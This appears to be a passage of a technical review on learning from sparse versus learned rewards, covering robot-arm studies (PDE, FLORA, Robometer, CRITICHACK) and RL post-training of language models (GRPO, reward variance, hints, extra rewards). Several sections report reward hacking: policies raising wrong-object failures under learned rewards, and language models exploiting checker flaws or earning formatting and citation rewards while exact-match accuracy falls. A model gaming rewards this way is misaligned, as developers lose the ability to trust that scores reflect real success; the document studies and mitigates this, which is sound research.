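The novelty bonus, which also used random network distillation, did slightly worse than action noise. This is stronger evidence than the Venture runs because each group of ten tasks got 15 million steps of training. PDE did best, but its lead over learned noise on hard tasks was 2.3 points, with standard errors of about five points.

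PDE leaves many tasks unsolved. With an earlier version of GR00T, 49 tasks started at zero success. Action noise produced some success on 9 of them and PDE on 11, with 6 in common. The 38 tasks that PDE left at zero include one on which action noise reached 92%. With a third policy, π0, each method produced some success on 13 of the 49 tasks that started at zero.

PDE looked more useful on a physical robot, where practice is hard to collect. After 128 practice episodes on each of three tasks, the average success rate had risen from 15% to 45% with PDE and to 20% with action noise, though each figure comes from only 60 test episodes.

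The new instructions have to be based on what the robot did wrong. Random rewordings of the original instruction did little better than action noise. PDE also can't create a skill that the policy lacks. It can redirect an arm from the mug to the door only because the policy can already push.

### What pretraining solves and what it leaves

On tasks close to its earlier training, a pretrained policy already succeeds some of the time, which largely removes the problem of finding a sparse reward. PPO can often make that success reliable without any shaping. On less familiar tasks, the policy may be in the same position as the arm that moved at random, and it then needs another source for its first success. Synthetic demonstrations have the best results so far, but they depend on a program that can already solve the task using information the robot won't have. New instructions are much easier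 to produce, but they work only when the policy can already make the necessary movements.

Pretraining doesn't correct a wrong reward, and a more capable policy may expose the flaw, as with the reward for the cup's height. In one of the altered LIBERO tasks, the robot had to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, but a plate and a bowl stood in the way. Opening the drawer pushed them aside by about 9 and 15 cm, yet the benchmark's check still counted the episode as a success. Kingetsu and colleagues noticed this and excluded the task from their results.

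## Replacing a sparse reward with a learned or machine-written one

A pretrained policy that sometimes succeeds may still learn slowly, because a single success signal per episode gives little information about which movements helped. Writing a denser reward by hand takes skill and usually several attempts. Instead, a language model can write the reward as code, a network can estimate progress from video, or a program can learn a reward from the agent's successes and failures.

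These rewards are often easier to learn from than a success signal, but they can be wrong in ways the designer never considered. Suppose a network uses video to score progress on the cup task from 0 to 1. The arm gets useful feedback as it reaches for the cup and lifts it. But if the network was trained mainly on videos of successful attempts, in which the cup always ends up on the right shelf, it may give a high score even when the arm puts the cup on the wrong one.

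### Language models that write reward code

Eureka, from 2023, is the best-known early example of a system that writes rewards by machine. It prompts a language model to write a reward function for a task, tries the code in simulation and uses the results to refine it. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Pixels* that such methods are hard to use on a physical robot because the code usually needs exact object positions, which a simulator can supply but a camera can't, and because refining it takes more practice than a real robot can do. The methods also often don't guarantee that the new reward leaves the task's best policy unchanged.

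Xu and colleagues' own method, FLORA, has the language model write a potential instead of a whole reward. It needs five demonstrations per task and no practice:

1. Track points on the gripper, the object and the target through each video, and convert their positions to coordinates centred on the object.
2. Have a language model divide the task into stages and label every moment of the demonstrations.
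3. Have a language model write several programs that turn the tracked points into a potential and a stage.
4. Tune the numbers in each program, such as distance thresholds, on three of the five demonstrations.
5. Score each program by how well its stages match the labels, how steadily its potential rises and how seldom its shaping reward is negative.
6. Show the language model the best programs with their scores and plots, ask for improvements, and repeat.

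The robot then trains on a success reward from an image classifier plus the change in potential. The next table shows the number of successes in 20 tests on a real arm for this combined reward, the success reward alone, and ReWiND, a model that estimates progress from video.

| Task | Training time | Success reward only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
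| | 60 minutes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| | 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The same box-opening reward also worked for two boxes it had not been designed on. After 30 minutes of training with this reward, the arm opened one box in 18 of 20 tests and the other in 17 of 20. With the success reward alone, it never opened either box.

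Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a neural network with the same inputs and training objective. On successful videos, the network's potential tracked time slightly better than the program's (a rank correlation of 0.99 versus 0.97), but it was worse at ranking a mixture of successful, partly successful and random episodes (0.60 versus 0.80). A score that simply rises with time fits five successful demonstrations very well, even if it doesn't distinguish failure from success.

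The shaping also preserves any mistakes in the success classifier, so the paper's claim that its design eliminates reward hacking by construction is too strong. FLORA adds a second potential that rises at each new milestone and never falls, so an arm that drops the object at the last moment keeps some credit. To preserve the goal, the program must still subtract this credit when the episode ends.

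### Models that judge progress from video

A progress model needs to see failures, but most robot datasets contain mainly successes. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, therefore produce failures deliberately:

1. Have a motion planner move objects in simulation, in five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place.
2. Disrupt some episodes, for example by shifting the grasp so that the gripper closes on air, or by twisting the arm so that it drops the object.
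3. Label every moment with a progress score that rises through the phases and falls after a failure.
4. Train a vision-language model to predict the score from the instruction, the current image and two earlier ones.

Including failures reduced the model's average error from 0.131 to 0.081. On a real arm, Fang and colleagues used the scores to improve π0, a pretrained policy, over 10 to 20 practice episodes. The arm stacked cups in 8 of 10 tests with the scores and 6 of 10 without them, and put a ball in a basket in 7 of 10 tests with them and 4 of 10 without. Across both tasks, that is 15 successes in 20 compared with 10 in 20, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). In simulation, with 500 tests per evaluation, Fang and colleagues describe the results only as "competitive or improved" compared with the success reward alone.

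In the simulated tests, the progress rewards in an episode totalled at most 1, the same as the reward for success, so without discounting, a failed episode can't outscore a successful one. But a policy that always holds the object near the goal may still outscore one that tries to place it and often drops it.

In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains for agents that started from scratch. A vision-language model divides 30 demonstration videos into K stages. One network then learns to recognise the current stage k, counting from 0, and another learns to estimate progress p within that stage. The reward on each step is (k + p)/K, or 1 if the task is complete. The table shows success rates in ManiSkill, a robot simulator, for the best policies saved during training.

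| Reward | Pull a cube | Push a cube | Pick up a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Learned stages and progress | 95.9% | 94.3% | 63.2% |
| Hand-written dense reward | 95.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

The stage network sometimes advanced to the next stage before the arm had a secure grip, so the arm learned to continue towards the target with an empty gripper. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues added a network that checks the grasp before any later stage can count.

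Whether the formula is a correct reward also depends on when the episode ends. With four stages, an arm halfway through the last one receives 0.875 per step. If 50 steps remain, staying there returns 43.75. Finishing at once returns 50 if the reward of 1 continues on every step, but only 1 if success ends the episode.

Progress information adds less when the policy is already fairly good. *Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) computed progress from the simulator's state using hand-written rules, which avoids the errors of a video model. Its policies trained in a simulated copy of the workspace and then did 90 tests on a real arm. Starting from a version of the pretrained policy π0.5 that succeeded 57% of the time, the method reached 84%, compared with 81% for PPO with a success-only reward. With new lighting, backgrounds and object positions, the figures were 72% and 68%. The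 confidence intervals overlap in both cases, and the two methods used different learning algorithms, so the progress labels may have contributed little.

### Rewards learned from success and failure

The third approach needs only the success signal. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, reward an agent for doing what it did in earlier successes:

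1. Run the starting policy and sort its episodes into successes and failures.
2. Train a classifier f(*s*,*a*) to estimate how likely it is that a state and action came from a success.
3. Train the policy on the reward below.
4. Sort the new episodes too, update the classifier and repeat.

r + λ clip( log [ f(s,a) / (1 − f(s,a)) ] )

Here r is the success reward, λ sets the weight of the added term, and the clip keeps that term within fixed limits. The logarithm is about 1.4 when f is 0.8 and about −1.4 when f is 0.2, so the agent gets feedback on every step.

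Tsao and colleagues prove that, if actions have no random effects, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the success rate. The proof works because an action that once led to success can do so again. With randomness, the agent can favour a worse action that has succeeded by luck. Suppose throw A succeeds 60% of the time and throw B 50%, but in the first ten attempts at each, A succeeds four times and B six. The added term is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, for A and 0.41 for B. With λ at 1, A is worth 0.19 and B 0.91, so to maximise this reward the agent should choose B, the worse throw, until more data corrects the estimate.

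Despite this problem, the method worked well on a real robot arm. On three tasks, it raised a pretrained policy's success rate above 80%, whereas training on the success reward alone made no progress on two of them. In simulation, π0 needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success on four tasks where it had started at 10–30%. The method did not outperform older ones in every test. When Tsao and colleagues trained agents from scratch with 200 demonstrations, it did no better than GAIL, which rewards an agent for resembling the demonstrations and ignores the success signal.

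The method helps with credit assignment, but it can't help the policy reach its first success. If the policy never succeeds and there are no demonstrations, the classifier has no successes to learn from. The method also spreads any error in the success signal to earlier steps. With the cup's height reward, for instance, the agent would get extra reward for the movements that lead to holding the cup in the air.

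### What reward models miss

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task, which gave a reference score that could fall as well as rise.

The best evaluators were good at judging whole attempts but much worse at following what happened during an attempt. Three of them, including the general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the most complete attempt at a task their highest final score at least three-quarters of the time, while random choice would pick it less than half the time.

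The first two numeric columns in the next table are correlations, for which 1 is perfect. The last two compare changes in the evaluator's score with changes in the reference, mostly at one-second intervals.

| Evaluator | Agreement with elapsed time, successful videos | Agreement with final completion | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock, ignoring the video | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | None reported |
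| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |

Researchers often test progress models by checking that scores rise over time in successful videos, but a score based only on elapsed time would pass that test perfectly. None of the evaluators Liang and colleagues tested reliably detected setbacks. Some missed nearly all of them, and others reported many that had not happened. In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Five of the nine evaluators plotted lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before.

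Wrong placements were especially hard to detect. General-purpose models noticed dropped objects fairly often, but they were barely more likely to report a setback after a wrong placement than at any other time. Specialised models did better, though none detected more than half of these errors. A wrong placement, unlike a drop, looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction.

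None of the evaluators could report that the camera view showed too little to judge. When a view contained no evidence about the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress.

### When success and wrong-object failures rise together

Training on a reward with this blind spot can make the mistake more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The simulator recorded whether each episode was a success, a wrong-object failure (the arm opened the upper drawer further but not the middle one) or some other failure. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

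Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned this policy with PPO on several rewards, using the same budget for each. The table shows changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test episodes, with margins of error of roughly three to five points.

| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
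| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| The simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The learned rewards raised both success and wrong-object failures, while the completion signal raised success without a clear change in wrong-object failures. On a real arm, with 120 tests for each reward, success rose after training with either Robometer or the completion signal. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of tests to 24.2% with Robometer and to 10.0% with the completion signal.

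Designers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high despite this because most failures were of other kinds, in which the arm made little progress and got a low score.

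To explain why both outcomes became more common, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training with a penalty, of weight β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under that penalty changes the probability of each episode τ according to its reward:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β)

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all episodes. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. As a rough estimate, if every episode received the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. A reward model that scores successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures can therefore still make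 both more common.

In this task, the learned reward had no clear advantage to offset its error. The starting policy already succeeded in about one in six episodes, so it could learn from the sparse completion signal, which raised success at least as much as the learned reward did. But a real robot may have no automatic completion signal.

Luo and colleagues turn the explanation into a test to run before training:

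1. Run the starting policy for a few hundred episodes.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. On a real robot, a person can do this from video.
3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other episode. In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube, and the starting policy chose between two cubes by position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. The test predicted trouble in one of three cube arrangements. Training with Robometer raised the share of wrong stacks in that arrangement from 20% to 69% and eliminated them in the other two.

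Luo and colleagues ran nine studies. The prediction was right in all of them, and in seven they made it before training. But all nine studies used the same two tasks, and the test covers only mistakes that the designer has thought to label.

If the test predicts trouble, the designer needs to change the reward, because weaker optimisation only slows the growth of these failures. After each simulated episode, Luo and colleagues returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its original position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score them. The arm then got no credit for opening the wrong drawer. With this reward, drawer success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed because the arm often nudged other drawers even in successful episodes.

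### Training a new agent on the same reward

A learned reward may work for the agent that trained alongside it but not for another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from comparisons. An agent produces short clips of behaviour, a judge picks the better clip in each pair, and a network learns a reward that fits those choices. The agent trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats. Here the judge was a program that chose clips using the true reward. McKinney and colleagues then froze the learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

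With HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, McKinney and colleagues gave the first agent between one million and eight million training steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. Training the first agent longer improved it but made the new agent worse. They suggest that a well-trained runner produces mostly good clips, so the network learns little about bad running and guides the new agent poorly when it starts out.

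Another experiment used a small two-room grid, where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The first agent mostly stayed inside, so the network had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave very high rewards there. With a single network, some new agents did better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

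The two experiments may involve different kinds of failure. In the grid, McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, so the bad results mean that the reward was misspecified. If their explanation for HalfCheetah is right, that reward may have been correct for good running but hard for an untrained agent to learn from. The test can't rule out misspecification there, because the new agent could instead have exploited the reward.

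### Choosing how to use a learned reward

Liang and colleagues argue that the harder a policy optimises against a reward, the more accurate the reward needs to be. Consistent with this, the evidence is stronger for using learned or machine-written rewards to choose between finished attempts than for training a policy on their scores alone.

| Use | What the score must get right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
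| Selecting the best of several attempts | The order of whole attempts | Good for the strongest evaluators |
| Filtering training data | The order of whole attempts | Good on average, but some kinds of failure can get through |
| Shaping alongside a success signal | Changes during an attempt | Gains on real robots range from large to uncertain |
| Serving as the only reward | All behaviour that training might produce | Success can rise together with a new kind of failure |

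Liang and colleagues found that the tenth of attempts with the highest Robometer scores contained about twice as many full successes as a random tenth. But on the drawer task, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer nearly as often as it succeeded, and Robometer scored those failures almost as high as successes. A filter that kept the high-scoring episodes would have kept many of these failures. A poor evaluator can also do harm when it is used to choose a robot's actions. In one study in the survey, the success rate fell to under a fifth when a badly matched model chose them.

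Shaping with a learned score is safer when a separate success signal still defines the goal and the score is used only as a potential, because errors in the score then can't change the best policy. Fang et al. and Yang et al. add the score itself at every step, which doesn't provide this guarantee.

If the learned score has to be the only reward, the designer should run Luo and colleagues' test first. During training, someone should also count each kind of failure separately, because the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem with the drawers.

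## The same problem in training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning also have to choose between a sparse signal they trust and a denser learned score. A language model is a policy that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one whole answer to a prompt. The reward usually comes only at the end of the answer, which may be thousands of tokens long.

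*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two main sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. RLHF suits qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, such as by comparing the model's answer with the known solution to a maths problem or running tests on code. RLVR is now the main way to train models that reason or act as agents.

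A typical RLVR reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It is usually closer to the true task than a reward model's score, though models sometimes exploit flaws in the checker. Its main weakness is that it is sparse.

### Comparing answers within a group

Many RLVR systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value network:

1. Sample G answers to the same prompt.
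2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Make every token in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

If one of 16 answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct answer gets 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. A rare success therefore gets extra weight. But if all 16 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

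Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability of such a wasted group. If each answer is correct with probability p, it is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Chance that all 16 answers score alike |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 85% |

At a success rate of 0.001, only about one group in 63 gives the model anything to learn from. That is roughly one useful group per 1,000 answers, the same 1/p wait as for the robot arm. The formula is symmetrical, but groups with only wrong answers matter more in practice, because they leave the model stuck on a problem it still has to learn. Groups with only correct answers just waste computing time.

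In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 Python programming problems, using groups of four answers. In 74% of the groups, all four answers received the same score, and training made almost no progress for about 600 steps.

A long run of zero rewards doesn't show whether a model is close to solving a problem. According to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), hard problems often stay unsolved for many steps and then become solvable abruptly. The wrong answers gave some indication of which problems the model would later solve, because on those problems its uncertainty about the next token was concentrated near the start of its answers, unlike on problems it never solved.

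### Success rates that are misleadingly low

A model can score poorly on problems it can solve, so developers should check what the score measures before deciding that a problem is too hard. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, Fu (2026) sampled eight answers from a small vision-language model for each of 52,964 maths problems. The training reward required a line in the form "Answer: X", and only 3.5% of the answers earned it. When Fu scored the same answers by their meaning, 43.4% were correct. Choosing hard problems by the strict score would have selected many that the model could solve but whose answers it hadn't formatted properly. A few examples of the format would probably help such a model more than easier problems would.

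Fu therefore used the score for meaning to select problems that the model solved at most once in eight attempts. On the 20,830 problems used for training, 3.6% of answers were correct. If every problem had exactly that success rate, 86% of groups of four answers would contain no correct answer. Fu measured the share of such groups at 85–97% at the start of training.

A limit on answer length can also make problems look too hard. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising one model's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. In a set of 15,470 problems, switching models moved 32.3% of them between the never-solved, sometimes-solved and always-solved groups. A published difficulty rating may therefore not apply to another model.

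### Reward models that barely separate likely answers

A reward model can give nearly the same score to all the answers a language model is likely to produce, though it rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that such similar scores slow learning even if the reward model is perfectly accurate.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues also consider reward variance, which for a given prompt is

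Var(r) = E[(r − E[r])²]

where the answers come from the current policy. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers. Suppose a reward model gives nonsense a score of −1 and gives three sensible answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect. But if the policy never writes nonsense and gives the three sensible answers equally often, the reward variance is only 0.00007.

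The theorem concerns the time that training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This time is at least on the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to both the reward used in training and the true reward. It holds because the policy gradient is small when all the likely answers score close to the average. Razin and colleagues prove that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

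For a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p), so a sparse reward on a hard problem is a special case of low variance. The bound is much weaker than the 1/p result for the lock, but it covers any language model that chooses tokens in the usual way. It also doesn't guarantee fast learning when the variance is high. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small updates, which real training only approximates.

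Razin and colleagues tested the idea on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgement. They trained five new reward models on pairs of answers ranked by ArmoRM, varying how many of the pairs came from Pythia's own answers. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between the true scores while keeping their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale, because multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its variance by 100.

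| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. These correlations are rough because they come from few rewards. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

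*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) found something similar when training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Rewarding only answers that exactly matched the reference led to fewer exact matches than either of two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words. This happened with all three random seeds. The paper suggests that partial credit helped by creating more differences in reward within each group, but it didn't establish this.

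Accuracy still matters because it determines whether a higher score means better answers. In the Pythia experiment, training for longer on a learned reward model made the true reward level off sooner, and it could then fall through reward hacking. Razin and colleagues compared four published reward models. One had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise correspondingly. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal when a developer uses it only to pick the best of several finished answers.

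The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a question has two equally good ways to answer it, and one reward model gives a high score only to the first while another gives a high score only to the second. A policy that already answers in the first way will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the better reward model for one policy can be the worse one for another. In their experiments with Pythia and Llama models, the reward model that led to the highest true reward varied with the starting policy. A developer should therefore measure a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its rewards on answers from the policy that will be trained, rather than rely on a general ranking of reward models.

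### When every answer scores zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that their model never solved. In the task, ten paths lead out from a centre, each with ten points. The model receives a list of connections and must write out the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The reward is 1 for the right path and 0 otherwise.

They tried a plain group-relative method and three methods designed for sparse rewards, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

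| Method | How it works | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Group-relative training | Compares five answers | All five scored zero |
| VinePPO | Values each step by completing the answer several times from before and after it | No completion succeeded, so every step had a value of zero |
| Progress rewards | Does the same, but another policy completes the answers | With a capable helper, many steps got feedback, but the model often ended up repeating characters or words |
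| Best-of-N training | Rewards at least one success in N attempts, to encourage variety | Large penalties for failure also led to repetition; a stronger restraint prevented this, but the model still never succeeded |

All four methods solved a small version with three paths of three points, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. VinePPO needed fewer updates than the plain method on this version. As with Tsao and colleagues' robot method, better credit assignment helped only when the model already had some successes.

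When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of easier problems, with five paths of five points, the plain method learned the hard task with the same reward. A model trained only on the five-by-five problems solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten problems, which means much of the skill carried over.

The easier problems helped only if they required the skill needed for the hard ones. When the easier problems had two paths of five points, the model learned to explore only two paths before answering. When they had five paths of two points, it learned to look up the answer in the list. In both cases it solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Mixing all the available sizes also worked, so the developer does not have to guess the right difficulty. These results come from one toy task with one small model, and the method still needs some problems the model can already solve.

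VinePPO and progress rewards give feedback on each step, calculated from final successes. A dense reward can be more useful if someone already knows what progress looks like. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Another language model gave partial credit for reaching any of five key parts of the solution.

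| Starting model | Before training | After training on the final answer only | After training with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Previously trained to avoid the right answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model that started at 0% earned more partial credit during training but never reached the final answer. The experiment also trained and tested on the same problem, with a reward that contained much of the solution. It shows that partial credit can help a weak starting policy succeed, but few developers could write such a reward for thousands of problems.

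Partial credit had a drawback in another of Clay and colleagues' experiments, where models had to produce an exact film quotation. Rewarding close attempts raised one model's success rate from 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% for an exact-match reward. But a model that had already learned the quotation did better with the exact-match reward, probably because the partial-credit reward gave too little extra for getting every word right.

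### Choosing problems and giving hints

Developers can also avoid wasted groups by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), medium-difficulty problems gave the best average results in all three model settings, for the same number of sampled answers. But developers have to update their selection because, as *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) points out, a hard problem can become easy as the model learns.

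Mahrooghi and colleagues train a small second network, the Selector, to do this:

1. Draw some candidate problems at random.
2. Have the Selector predict how much the model's scores on each problem will vary.
3. Usually train on the problem with the highest prediction, but sometimes pick one at random.
4. Retrain the Selector regularly on the model's recent results.

The target for each prediction is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate measured in the group. It is largest when p is one half. The Selector can make predictions for problems the model has never tried, which is useful when the collection contains over three million problems. On five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this method raised accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points over ordinary GRPO and needed 28–64% fewer steps to match GRPO's final accuracy. Both methods used eight processors, but this method used one of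 them to run the Selector.

Selection largely avoids problems that the model never solves, but hints can make them usable. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.3, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains both right and wrong ones rises from 1.6% to 99.7%. A hint that gives away the whole solution doesn't help, because then every answer is right.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, have the model write its own hints. When every attempt in a group fails, the model turns a reference solution into a short plan, which the training program adds to the prompt. If the next group also fails, the plan becomes more detailed. The reward is unchanged, and the finished model gets no hints. Across six benchmarks, this raised the average scores of three models by 1.2 to 2.0 points compared with GRPO. Hints from the current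 model worked better than hints fixed at the start, probably because they changed with the model's ability.

Jiang and colleagues' robot method also updated the policy for the original instruction, but Liao and colleagues kept the hint in the prompt when updating the model and relied on the skill carrying over to prompts without hints. They found training much less stable when they sampled answers with a hint but updated the model as if the prompt had no hint.

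Fu compared hints with other sources of help on the visual maths problems, training with each method for 500 steps. The table shows the resulting accuracy on hard problems held out from training and on DynaMath, a separate set of maths problems.

| Method | Hard problems | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|
| No training | About 0% | 25.8% |
| GRPO | 41.0% | 27.5% |
| GRPO with hints that fade out | 51.4% | 31.2% |
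| Imitating a larger model, no task reward | 40.5% | 29.1% |
| GRPO plus imitation that fades out | 49.6% | 30.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained value network | 39.2% | 27.0% |
| The same, with a different loss for the value network | 53.6% | 31.9% |

Hints helped, and so did changing only how the value network learned. The better version of the network predicts a probability for each range of returns instead of a single number. Fu ran each method only once, so small differences mean little. Plain GRPO also did better than its wasted groups might suggest. Each step used 256 groups, so even if 85–97% were entirely wrong, about 8 to 38 still gave the model something to learn from.

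Written criticism is another kind of help. In Singh, Sredharan and colleagues' method, one model attempts a problem, a second model comments on the attempt, and the first tries again. On a set of 500 maths problems, the first model scored 36.6% after ordinary GRPO and 39.6% with comments from an untrained critic. It scored 46.6% when the critic was also trained, with a reward for comments that led to correct second attempts. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it uses two models and two attempts, but the method also beat a single GRPO-trained model with three billion parameters, which scored 41.4%.

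### Extra rewards that outweigh correctness

Developers often add rewards for clear formatting, brevity or visible reasoning. These can give useful feedback while correct answers are still rare, but the model can also learn to optimise them at the expense of correctness.

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 extra rewards for training on school-level word problems. Each training run combined one of them with three fixed rewards for correctness and format. They measured results with an F1 score that reflects both how many answers were right and how often the model gave an answer in a readable format. Training with the fixed rewards alone gave a score of 0.609. For three of the extra rewards, training collapsed and the scores fell to 0.059, 0.105 and 0.172. Ahmadi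 and colleagues blame large penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct. These penalties dominated the updates before the model had found good behaviour, so the rewards may have been deceptive rather than misspecified.

Five extra rewards drawn at random, including the worst one, gave a score of 0.047. The best combination of five scored 0.795 and raised accuracy from 43.8% to 66.0%. Ahmadi and colleagues chose the rewards using the same test questions, so this gain is probably somewhat too high.

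The best single extra reward also didn't depend on correctness. It gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, the same as the fixed reward for a correct answer. The model could earn both at once, so this reward didn't compete with correctness. Once every answer in a group has at least three lines, it also cancels out in the group comparison, and only the other rewards affect how the answers rank.

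*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model trained to search for information and then answer questions. Its reward added word overlap with the correct answer to separate scores for behaviour such as citing evidence and searching efficiently, so the model could earn points for good-looking behaviour without being right. By step 1,000, the total reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum answer length didn't prevent a later collapse.

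Verma's remedy was to make the extra rewards depend on correctness:

reward = F + F σ(F) × (extra rewards)

Here F is the word overlap, from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function. If the extra rewards total 0.5, a completely wrong answer now gets 0 instead of 0.5, and a perfect answer gets about 1.37. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking, while training on word overlap alone collapsed. The evidence comes from one practitioner's runs on a small budget, so other projects may find different results.

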